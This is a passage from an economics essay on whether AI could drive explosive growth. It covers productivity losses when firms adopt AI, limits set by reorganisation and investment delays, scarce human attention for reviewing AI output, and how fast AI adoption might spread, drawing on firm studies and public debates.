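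They also studied a second set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms, using data from 2012 and 2017. The table shows the difference in TFP associated with one standard deviation more AI use, which is a typical difference between two plants or two firms.

| Comparison | Difference in TFP |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 with similar size, equipment, management and other technology | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
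| Plants that adopted AI only because they did not lack the expertise | About −44% |

McElheran and colleagues got the last estimate by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that this difference affected productivity only through AI use. Even if they are right, the estimate applies to about 3% of plants, and they do not consider it typical. The 1–2% losses are a better guide to the average adopter.

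Adopters accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that their losses reflected real disruption as well as uncounted investment. Plants at least 25 years old suffered most. They dropped successful management practices, such as making sure that front-line workers knew the production targets, and this explains roughly half of their loss. Adopting AI apparently destroyed some of the intangible capital these plants already had.

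Sales, employment and output per worker grew faster through 2021 at firms that were using AI in 2017 than at other firms. This fits the rising part of the J-curve, but the comparison includes only firms that survived, so it may overstate the typical gain. The study also could not establish when the gains overtook the losses.

Large listed companies show a similar pattern in profits. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that companies in the early stages of integrating AI were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had integrated it deeply were about 6% more profitable. But profitable companies may have had more to spend on AI, and AI use had no significant link to revenue per employee.

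These studies all measure the cost of starting to use AI. To find out whether the cost recurs, researchers would have to follow the same firms through a second and third reorganisation and see whether each was as expensive as the first.

### When a recurring cost becomes a cap

A cost can recur forever without slowing growth. Greenwood (1997), in *The Third Industrial Revolution*, cites calculations that adopting new technology costs perhaps 10% of GDP, about 20 times as much as inventing it. Suppose AI raised this cost permanently to 40% of output. That would leave a third less output for everything else, but this remainder could grow as fast as before, as long as it still covered the other investment that growth requires. At 30% annual growth, it would return to its previous level in about a year and a half.

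The cost becomes a cap if firms have to build more intangible capital before they can produce more. The calculation below is new and does not come from any of these papers. Let O be the amount of usable intangible capital, and suppose that output Y needs it in a fixed ratio, so that doubling output takes twice as much. Firms can put at most a share s of output into reorganising. Each year a fraction δ of the intangible capital becomes useless because methods have gone out of date. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the earlier feedback equations.) Then, at most,

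O' = sY − δO

Dividing by O gives the highest possible growth rate, for intangible capital and for output:

s(Y/O) − δ

If an economy has an annual output (Y) of 100 and intangible capital (O) of 100, and can spend 30% of its output on reorganising (s = 0.3), it has 30 a year to spend. If 20% of its intangible capital becomes outdated each year (δ = 0.2), it needs 20 of that to replace outdated methods, which leaves 10 for expansion. Growth therefore cannot exceed 10% a year. A more capable AI model raises this limit only if it changes s, Y/O or δ.

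Those numbers are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them.

| Change to the example | Highest growth rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Methods never go out of date (δ = 0) | 30% |
| Methods go out of date faster (δ = 0.3) | 0% |
| Firms can spend more on reorganising (s = 0.4) | 20% |
| Output needs half as much intangible capital (Y/O = 2) | 40% |

Growth is limited even if methods last forever, because every expansion requires more reorganising. The fixed ratio between output and intangible capital is therefore a stronger assumption than obsolescence.

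The ratio is plausible for a chain of clinics that has to train a team and set up routines at every new site, but much less plausible for software. As McElheran and colleagues note, a firm can reuse data, software and a trained AI system at almost no extra cost, so a process designed once may serve a thousand customers or a million.

Even a slow improvement in the ratio of output to intangible capital would remove the cap on growth. If better AI raised that ratio by 10% a year, growth could start at 20% and pass 30% in just under three years. For a company that reorganises once and then gets more from the same arrangements with each better model, reorganising is close to a one-off cost.

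### Does faster innovation make methods go out of date sooner?

If each advance in AI made existing methods obsolete sooner, faster innovation would lower the cap on growth. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998) model an economy in which every new generation of general-purpose technology needs its own complementary inputs. Output grows slowly or falls while firms develop those inputs, and growth speeds up only once there are enough of them. The next generation then starts the cycle again.

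In that model, firms go through repeated delays, each followed by growth. But if a new generation of technology arrived before firms had gained much from the last one, they would seldom benefit because they would always be preparing.

Greenwood, drawing on work with Mehmet Yorukoglu, emphasises the time people need to learn. A cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, added no new machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour rose by 2.3% a year, or nearly 60% over the period. If the owners had replaced the machines every five years, the workers would have lost some of their experience each time. When technology improves faster, more equipment is new, so the average worker has less experience with the equipment they use.

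Greenwood uses this to explain the 1970s. After 1974 the price of new equipment fell faster, a sign of quicker technical progress, but growth in American labour productivity dropped from about 2% a year to 0.8%.

Bessen (2003), in *Technology Adoption Costs and Productivity Growth*, offers partial evidence from manufacturing. Official figures put productivity growth at 1.52% a year from 1949 to 1973 and 0.52% from 1974 to 1983. Correcting for adoption costs raises the later figure to about 1%, which accounts for roughly half of the slowdown. Over 1974–88, the corrected rate was 1.45% to 1.76%, about the same as before 1974. So adoption costs may have hidden some growth for a decade or so, but they did not permanently lower it. The slowdown could also have had other causes. Bessen notes that models like Greenwood and Yorukoglu's assume these costs rise with the pace of technical change.

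Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, goes much further in a Fortune commentary, *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), arguing that "the faster we innovate, the slower we grow". Lu cites a McKinsey survey in which only 21% of organisations using AI had redesigned their workflows from end to end. That figure is better evidence for a delay than for a cap, because if most firms have not yet reorganised once, repeated reorganisation cannot explain their weak results.

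Faster obsolescence could still lower a cap on growth substantially. As a rough illustration, suppose that all the spending in Greenwood's figure of 10% of GDP went into intangible capital, that a tenth of that capital became obsolete each year, and that the economy grew at 2% a year. Output must then have been 1.2 times the stock of intangible capital (Y/O = 1.2). If firms tripled their spending to 30% of output, the cap on growth would be 26% a year with obsolescence at the same rate, 16% at twice the rate, and 6% at three times the rate.

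But firms have some control over how often they reorganise. When a better model comes out, a firm's existing methods lose value because competitors can now do better, but the firm can usually still produce as much with them as before. It could skip three generations of AI and reorganise for the fourth, paying for one reorganisation instead of four. In the formula, δ should therefore include only methods that firms can no longer use, perhaps because a supplier has withdrawn the old model.

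This makes the zero-growth row in the table unlikely, because firms would reorganise less often before growth fell to zero. Competition could still push them to reorganise more often than is good for the economy, since part of each firm's gain comes from taking customers from its rivals.

### Cheaper reorganisation and new firms

AI might also make intangible capital cheaper. Much of it is software, documentation, training material and tidy data, which AI can already help produce. In the 10% example, a 40% fall in the cost of reorganising would raise the cap to 30%, because the same spending would buy two-thirds more intangible capital. A 50% fall would raise it to 40%.

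Growth could still be explosive if AI did half of the work of reorganising for almost nothing and people did the rest at the old cost. If AI could take over only a fifth, the cap would rise to just 17.5%. None of the firm studies above tests whether AI has made reorganising cheaper. The factory data are from before generative AI, the kind most likely to help with writing software and training staff.

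New firms have a different advantage because they have no old routines to replace. McElheran and colleagues found that younger firms lost less productivity when they adopted AI. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021.

However, the economy still bears the cost of obsolescence when new firms replace old ones. When a start-up drives an older company out of business, the older company's routines and much of its staff's experience become useless, just as they would have if it had reorganised. The start-up also has to build its own intangible capital. New firms raise the cap only if they can build this capital more cheaply or need less of it per unit of output. A company designed around AI from the start, with few employees to train and coordinate, might well need less.

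### How slow would investment have to be?

The calculations so far assume that spending on reorganisation takes effect immediately. In practice, a company may spend money for years before the new arrangement works. Erdil and Besiroglu examine a delay of this kind in an appendix about investment in general. They consider an economy that can build everything it needs, including AI workers. Without delays it would grow at a rate g, but actual investment only gradually catches up with what people are trying to invest. If the average delay is 1/η years, growth settles at

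(−η + √(η² + 4ηg)) / 2

This has the same form as the earlier equation for a frontier that advances only through use, so here too a delay permanently lowers the growth rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that delay has little effect on growth unless it averages well over 18 months. They think a delay of a few years is likely, and in their worked example it reduces growth to about 62% of what it would have been. They consider this reduction small enough to ignore, given how uncertain their other numbers are.

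The table applies their formula to several growth rates and delays.

| Growth without delay | Average delay of 18 months | Average delay of 3 years | Average delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 19% | 13% |
| 60% | 38% | 31% | 20% |
| 100% | 55% | 43% | 27% |

Whether the delay matters depends on how far growth would otherwise exceed 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000-per-worker example, growth only just passes that threshold, so even an 18-month delay would take it well below. If growth would otherwise be 100%, the average delay would have to be nearly eight years to bring it under 30%.

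A delay in investment sets no absolute ceiling on growth, unlike the fixed ratio between output and intangible capital. Cheaper AI raises g, and a higher g raises growth however long the delay, although less than proportionally. With a ten-year delay, growth would reach 30% if g were 120%.

Erdil and Besiroglu were considering chips and machines, which companies can order and install fairly quickly. Reorganisation may well take longer. Agrawal and colleagues report that the productivity benefits of earlier information technology took several years to appear, which suggests that the three-year column is closer to the average delay than the 18-month one.

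## Can scarce human attention and approval limit growth?

A firm that has finished reorganising around AI may still need people to decide what the AI should do and to check what it has done. Buying more computing power doesn't give its managers more hours to do this. If more output always requires more human attention, the supply of attention could limit growth however capable AI becomes.

Catalini, Hui and Wu make this argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They expect the cost of doing most work to fall towards the cost of computing, while the cost of checking it still depends on human time. Growth would then depend on how much work people can check and take responsibility for.

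### Managers' time as a fixed factor

Economists studied the scarcity of managers long before AI. Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) argues that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can expand. As Mahoney (2009) summarises her reasoning in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, new managers become fully useful only after working with the firm and with each other, and the existing managers have to teach them. A firm that expands faster than its managers can train new ones becomes less efficient.

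Suppose that training a new manager takes half a year of an experienced manager's time, and that managers can spare a tenth of their time for it. The management team can grow by at most 20% a year. This limits how fast the firm grows, but not how large it eventually becomes, because the new managers can later train others. The limit would matter much less if AI agents could do managers' work, because a firm could copy a trained agent as often as it liked.

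In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, Lucas (1978) assumes that people differ in managerial talent and models a firm as one manager with the workers and equipment that manager controls. Doubling the workers and equipment less than doubles output, because the manager has less attention to give to each part. Economists use the term "span of control" for the amount one person can oversee.

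In Luis Garicano's model of hierarchies, published in 2000, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to an expert, whose attention is limited. If each worker meets 1,000 problems a year and passes on 5% of them, and the expert spends half an hour on each one passed on, then each worker uses 25 hours of expert time a year. An expert who works 1,800 hours a year can therefore support 72 workers, or 360 if workers need help with only 1% of problems.

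The same arithmetic applies to a person who supervises AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models a hierarchy in which AI agents can do the routine work and can also handle exceptions as experts. According to IESE, the business school that supported the research, AI that can do the expert's job makes experts less scarce, and firms become larger and more productive. Human attention is a fixed factor in such an economy only if a person still has to handle some of the problems.

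### How much does a fixed amount of attention matter?

Suppose the total amount of human attention, M, stays fixed while the amount of work that AI supplies, X, grows by 30% a year. The effect on output, Y, depends on how easily AI can substitute for human attention.

With strict proportions, AI can't make up for it at all. If each unit of output needs c hours of approval, then

Y = min(X, M/c)

and output cannot outgrow approvals. If people have enough spare time to approve twice today's output, growth continues at 30% for 2.6 years and then stops.

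In the Cobb–Douglas form, the elasticity of substitution is exactly one:

Y = X^(1 − μ) · M^μ

Here μ is the share of income that goes to human attention. Output grows at roughly 1 − μ times the growth rate of X, so if μ is 0.2, growth falls from 30% to 23%. Lucas's theory takes this form if large and small firms grow at the same average rate.

With an elasticity below one, the formula is

Y = ((1 − μ) · X^ρ + μ · M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

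where ρ is negative and depends on the elasticity as before, μ is attention's initial share of income, and X and M both start at one. However large X becomes, output can never exceed μ^(1/ρ) times its starting level. If μ is 0.2 and the elasticity is one half, that ceiling is a fivefold gain.

The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, with μ set to 0.2 wherever it applies and no spare attention at the start.

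| | After 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proportions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elasticity of one half | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 67 |
| AI needs no human attention | 1.3 | 3.7 | 14 | 190 |

After one year, an elasticity of one half would be almost impossible to tell from Cobb–Douglas. The difference would be clearer in incomes, because with an elasticity of one half, the share going to human attention rises from 20% to 78% in ten years. Firms would then be paying most of their revenue to the people who approve things, so they would have a very strong reason to find ways to need fewer approvals.

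The Cobb–Douglas row assumes that AI input can keep growing faster than output. An economy can't keep raising the share of output it spends on AI forever, so in the long run AI has to keep getting cheaper. For output to grow by 30% a year, each dollar has to buy about 7% more AI each year if μ is 0.2, and 30% more if μ is 0.5. Fixed attention doesn't rule out explosive growth in this case, but such growth would end if AI stopped getting cheaper.

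### Approving a smaller share of output

The strict-proportions limit assumes that people approve all output. If only a share of it needs approval, and each approval takes the same time as before, output can grow as fast as that share shrinks. For 30% growth with M fixed, the share has to fall by

1 − 1/1.3 = 23% a year

The share of output that people approve would fall from 100% to 27% after five years, 7% after ten and 0.5% after twenty. If the share fell by only 5% a year, growth could not exceed about 5%. If it stopped falling at 1%, output could never exceed a hundred times the amount people could approve in full.

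A 23% fall could happen even if people approved the same amount each year, as long as all the growth came from work that needed no approval. Faster or broader approvals would also help. For example, a director who approves a department's budget no longer has to approve each purchase.

People could also spend more of their time on approvals. If approvals now take up a tenth of working hours and AI took over all other work, people could spend ten times as many hours on them. That would allow almost nine years of growth at 30% a year, but this increase in hours could happen only once.

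Those extra reviewers would need enough expertise to judge the work. Catalini and colleagues point out that experts develop their judgement by doing routine work early in their careers. If AI takes over that work, fewer people will become experts, and the supply of useful attention could shrink as demand for it grows.

### What happened when programmers got faster

Programming is a good place to look for this bottleneck, because programmers use AI heavily and often review each other's work. They usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and discuss before the change becomes part of the program.

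*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. It reached the goal in the tenth month.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
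| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

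Careful review at this company therefore behaved much like a fixed factor. But output still grew faster than review, which could not have happened if every change had required a fixed amount of it. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell by about a quarter in little more than a year, which is close to how fast that share would have to fall across a whole economy to allow 30% growth.

The change did not obviously harm quality. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues warn that such measures can miss defects, incidents after release and code that is hard to maintain. Much of the lost review may have had little value anyway, since reviewers were already approving about half of all changes without comment.

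AI-written changes still took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for author, date and size. That could mean that reviewers were overloaded, or that the AI-written changes were more complicated in ways the data did not capture.

The doubling may not all be due to AI. He and his colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, perhaps because of better models and automated review, but the researchers could not separate those effects from other changes at the company.

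Many open-source projects also get little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI received no explicit review before project members closed them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific developers. The review rate for contributors the study calls fleet operators fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

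### From code to finished software

More accepted changes do not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to measure AI's effect at each stage of production. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Using every generation of tools raised the number of commits (the small bundles of changes programmers save as they work) by 180%, but raised releases (the finished versions developers publish) by only 30%.

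The table gives the separate effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and of agents that work under a developer's supervision.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model best fits the autocomplete results when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25 and people supply about a quarter of the input at each stage. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. After all five later stages, releases would rise by about 9%.

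That ceiling assumes that human effort at each stage stays fixed. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time testing and reviewing it, so the true ceiling is probably higher. AI can also help at the later stages. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's maximum for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving up the production chain as AI improves.

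Some of the drop between commits and releases may have causes other than scarce attention. The measurements cover about 30 weeks after adoption, and a large project can take longer to release. A developer may publish a new version every month regardless of how much is in it. AI also tends to write longer code, which exaggerates the gain in lines of code. Before a release, people decide what is worth building as well as review the code, so the results show a bottleneck somewhere after code-writing but don't establish that it is review.

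Users' attention may also be scarce. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before the increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of these apps may be bad, but Demirer and colleagues could not rule out that people lack the time to find and try more new software. Faster review would not give users more time, although the economy could still grow by producing things that take up less of it.

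### Frey's verification tax

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. A spreadsheet can spread a user's mistake, but it calculates correctly, so the user doesn't need to redo the sums. AI can make convincing errors, and finding them takes much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls the time spent on this a verification tax. For example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that AI had invented. The opposing lawyers, not the firm's own reviewers, found the errors.

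Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief. If AI can draft it instantly but the lawyer needs four hours to check it, the lawyer can produce 2.5 times as many briefs in the same time. Cheaper drafting cannot raise that figure. A tenfold gain would require cutting the checking time to one hour.

Frey supports the argument with two earlier studies. In one, an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive in a job where the work is standard and the answers are easy to judge. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI, largely because they spent time instructing it, waiting for it and correcting its work. The second study used early-2025 tools, and the gains He and colleagues measured suggest its result is out of date for many programmers. But He and colleagues found little gain in older code, which is consistent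 with Frey's view that the benefit depends on the task.

The verification tax would cap growth only if checking time stayed the same, and Frey does not argue that it will. Frey recommends audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards for checking, and writes that AI's potential will remain limited until institutions catch up, which describes a delay, possibly a long one.

### Can people safely check less?

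Inspecting a random sample of a given size takes the same amount of attention however much AI produces. If people check 10,000 randomly chosen items and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, whether AI produced a million items or a billion. But an error rate just under that limit would still mean almost 300 serious errors in a million items, and almost 300,000 in a billion. A business can tolerate that if the items are invoices and it can refund the customers. Sampling is much less useful where a single error could be a disaster.

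AI can also check AI's work, as it increasingly did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Suppose AI makes mistakes in 2% of its work and an automated checker catches 90% of them. Mistakes remain in 0.2% of the work, and an equally good second checker reduces that to 0.02% if its misses are unrelated to the first's. Catalini and colleagues object that AI systems tend to share blind spots. If 5% of the original mistakes escaped every checker, at least 0.1% of the work would still contain errors however many checkers the firm added. Human reviewers, working tests and checkers built in very different ways are valuable mainly because they miss different mistakes.

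Another approach is to save human attention for work where mistakes would cost the most. If a check costs $50 and AI makes an error 1% of the time, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $5,000. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to $50,000. Suppose also that tasks with ten times as much at stake are a tenth as common. The share of work worth checking then falls in proportion to the error rate, and 30% annual growth requires the error rate to fall by 23% a year.

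This calculation assumes that the stakes stay the same, but Frey expects them to rise as AI goes from writing text to moving money and changing records. An agent could also make thousands of decisions that each look harmless but together cause a large loss.

Someone still has to pay when a mistake gets through. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract between AI agents, and whether that person should be liable for something no human could fully understand. Insurance is one possible answer, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on their ability to guarantee what AI does. An insurer can cover many unrelated mistakes fairly cheaply, but would find it much harder to cover a fault in a widely used model that caused thousands of firms to make the same mistake on the same day.

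People could also keep control by setting goals and rules while AI managers supervised the work. If one person directs ten AI managers and each of those directs ten agents, that person oversees 100 agents. Each further layer multiplies the number of agents by ten, enough for almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. But some of what the person intended can be lost at each layer. If each layer carried out 95% of what the layer above intended, only about 74% of the original intention would survive six layers. A person at the top who approved everything without reading it would still be responsible for the work but would have little control over it.

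Firms may skip checks on AI work even when that is unwise. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm gains from using unverified AI while other people bear part of the risk, so competition pushes firms to check too little. Measured output could then grow quickly while a rising share of it was faulty or not what anyone wanted. Scarce attention would permanently cap measured growth only if something stopped firms from skipping checks, such as customers who refuse unchecked work or laws that require human sign-off.

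## Can AI agents speed up their own adoption?

When a firm adopts a technology, someone has to connect it to the firm's records, change the software around it, write new procedures and train the staff. People did all of this for earlier technologies. AI agents could do much of it, so adoption might speed up as AI improves. In that case, slow adoption today would be weak evidence of how long the rest of the rollout will take.

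### The comparison with skilled immigrants

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts new technologies, which take decades to spread through an economy, with skilled, enterprising immigrants, who join it at once. An immigrant engineer finds a job, learns the employer's systems and asks a colleague when something is unclear, and nobody has to redesign the company first. Byrnes argues that AI able to do the same things would fit in just as easily.

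In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), Byrnes argues that economics misleads people about future AI partly by teaching them to treat it as capital. Capital such as an injection-moulding machine does nothing until somebody finds a use for it. The AI Byrnes has in mind would be more like labour, because it could learn new skills, operate robots after little practice, and found and run companies. Economies already absorb extra workers without running out of work for them, because a growing population raises both demand and supply for almost every product.

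The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, goes further, arguing that AI workers would be easier to take on than people. A new AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever other copies had learned there. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm could run another copy of a model that had already proved itself. Companies routinely hire people anyway, so Patel expects them to take on capable AI very quickly.

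The comparison with immigration makes immigration sound easier than it is. Tharenou and Kulik note that skilled migrants often report bad experiences at work that hinder their integration (described in Social Science Space, 2020). Employers also have long experience hiring people, and they can rely on standard contracts, references, professional licences and courts to settle disputes. Much of this doesn't yet exist for AI agents that handle a company's money.

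How easily AI workers fit into a firm also depends on how many join. A firm of a thousand can fit ten new engineers into existing teams, but to absorb ten thousand it would need new projects, new customers and a different way of making decisions. The comparison with immigrants therefore works better for the first AI workers in a company than for a rollout that multiplies its output.

### Missing ability or slow adoption?

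Byrnes was writing about future AI, and said that the language models of 2025 would fail if asked to found a company and run it for years. The argument therefore doesn't explain why existing AI has spread slowly. Patel's explanation is that the models lack abilities that most jobs require, and that talk of slow diffusion is "cope", an excuse that hides this. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argues that firms would readily spend trillions on AI that could do their jobs. Patel estimated that AI developers' revenue was about four orders of magnitude too low for their models to be that capable.

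Patel gives the example of a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A person can learn this task from a few corrections. An AI researcher said that training a model to do it would be easy, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a new training process for every laboratory and every small task would not be worthwhile.

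An economist would call the cost of fitting AI to that laboratory an adoption friction, while Patel would call it a missing ability, because a model that learned on the job would not need the fitting. Both descriptions are accurate, but Patel's implies that better AI will remove the cost, in which case slow adoption now would not be evidence of a permanent cap on growth. Missing ability can't fully explain slow adoption, though, since people who do similar work differ widely in how much they use the same AI.

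Patel has since changed the forecast but kept the explanation. In December 2025, Patel expected AI with human-like abilities within a decade or two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that the models are less productive at work because they are weak at learning.

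Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed with part of this explanation when Patel put it forward in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His example was Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which is very easy for a developer to set up. Large companies still adopt it many months later than individual developers and start-ups, because lawyers have to review it and security and compliance teams have to approve it. Executives also have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using it.

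Some of the delay comes from work that AI could do but that somebody has to ask for. For example, a company may need to rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei pointed out that the model can rewrite it, but a person still has to notice the problem and tell the model to fix it.

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". If developers had AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center", he thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, and he finds it hard to believe that it would take even five. Robots might take another year or two. These delays are short compared with electricity's. But he also guesses that the whole economy would grow by 10–20% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

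Patel replied that if established companies such as JPMorgan did not want the AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. This would avoid the long process of persuading an old firm to change, though a new drug company would still have to run clinical trials. Amodei expects trials to get much faster, within limits.

Uncertainty about adoption can also hold back the supply of AI. A developer has to order data centres a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. So Anthropic has to buy less computing than it would need if adoption turned out to be very fast.

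### What Anthropic's revenue can show

Amodei's main evidence for fast adoption was Anthropic's revenue. It rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, roughly tenfold each year. It grew by another few billion in January 2026.

These figures suggest that large organisations do not need decades to buy AI. Sales grew tenfold a year even though legal reviews and security checks took time. According to Amodei, some customers wanted Claude Code so much that they took shortcuts in their usual buying procedures.

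We can learn much less from these figures about where adoption will stop, because a product that eventually does 5% of the world's work could have the same sales so far as one that eventually does all of it. Anthropic's $10 billion in revenue is 0.02% of the $50 trillion a year that Patel thinks the world pays in wages. At tenfold growth a year, its revenue would pass that total in less than four years, so growth has to slow down. Amodei guessed that the slowdown would begin in 2026.

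Revenue also reflects new customers, heavier use by existing ones, better models and sales won from competitors. A firm that pays $1 million for AI and saves $10 million adds the same amount to Anthropic's revenue as one that pays $1 million and gains nothing. To tell whether AI is speeding up its own adoption, we would need to know how long each customer takes to go from buying it to using it fully, and whether that time shrinks with each new model. Amodei gave no figures for this.

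### Adoption at human speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if it keeps improving quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (analysed in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*) divides the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users adopt them, and finally organisations, laws and customs change. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour.

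They argue that slow adoption also slows the technology itself, because developers have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to collect data on real roads. Tests before release can also mislead. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

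Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the things people know but have never written down. An AI agent can read every file in a company without learning why the staff ignore an official procedure. Patel's point about reading all the messages and files in minutes assumes the important knowledge is in them.

In a 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, and a cleverer design would not solve that problem. They add that earlier technology has already sped up many of the steps that AI handles well, so those steps seldom hold up the work.

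An example that Narayanan and Kapoor give of slow adoption also shows how software can speed it up. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically. Users did not have to learn anything new, because the software chose for them. Some of what looks like slow human learning may disappear in the same way.

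Other writers question how far tacit knowledge will hold AI back. Talamàs, discussed in the previous section, argues that unlike older automation, AI can handle work that nobody can reduce to written rules. In *Minds and machines*, Pedota (2026) observes that the standard theory of how firms absorb outside knowledge assumes that only people learn. An AI agent could learn too, by studying how staff handled thousands of past cases, sitting in on meetings and asking questions.

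Even so, what an agent learns has to reach the rest of the organisation. Texas McCombs' *Being Smart About Smart Tech* describes public bodies where most staff use language models but the organisations don't necessarily learn from it. Organisations learn partly through discussion and disagreement, and staff who each get answers from a chatbot may discuss and disagree less with each other.

Second Thoughts suggests two other reasons AI might spread faster than earlier technologies did. A flexible enough AI might adapt to existing jobs, so firms would not have to reorganise them as they did for those technologies. Bolder firms could also take customers from cautious ones that adopt AI slowly, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

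In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But in a shorter version of the essay, the blogger objects that a gradual start does not make AI a continuation of past technologies. Economic growth could also start slowly and speed up later, as in the earlier S-curve example, where output grew by 3% at first and by 30% three decades later.

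Narayanan and Kapoor argue for delay or flattening, not a permanent cap. They don't claim that AI's effects will stay gradual forever, and they decline to predict what follows the world they describe. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere near. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, whose findings Patel cites, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, but faster AI research is not enough by itself to get something like a new air traffic control system approved.

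### How much faster could a rollout be?

The two sides disagree mainly about how much of adoption only people can do. That share matters more than the speed of the AI because speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part used to take (Amdahl's law).

Amodei mentioned the law when discussing Anthropic's own work. Some of its engineers no longer wrote any code by hand, yet he put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%. Even a 20% speed-up cuts total time by only a sixth, because the engineers' other work still took as long as before.

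Suppose a rollout would take T years if people did all the work. If people still have to do steps that take up a fraction h of that time, and AI does the rest s times faster, the rollout takes

T · (h + (1 − h)/s)

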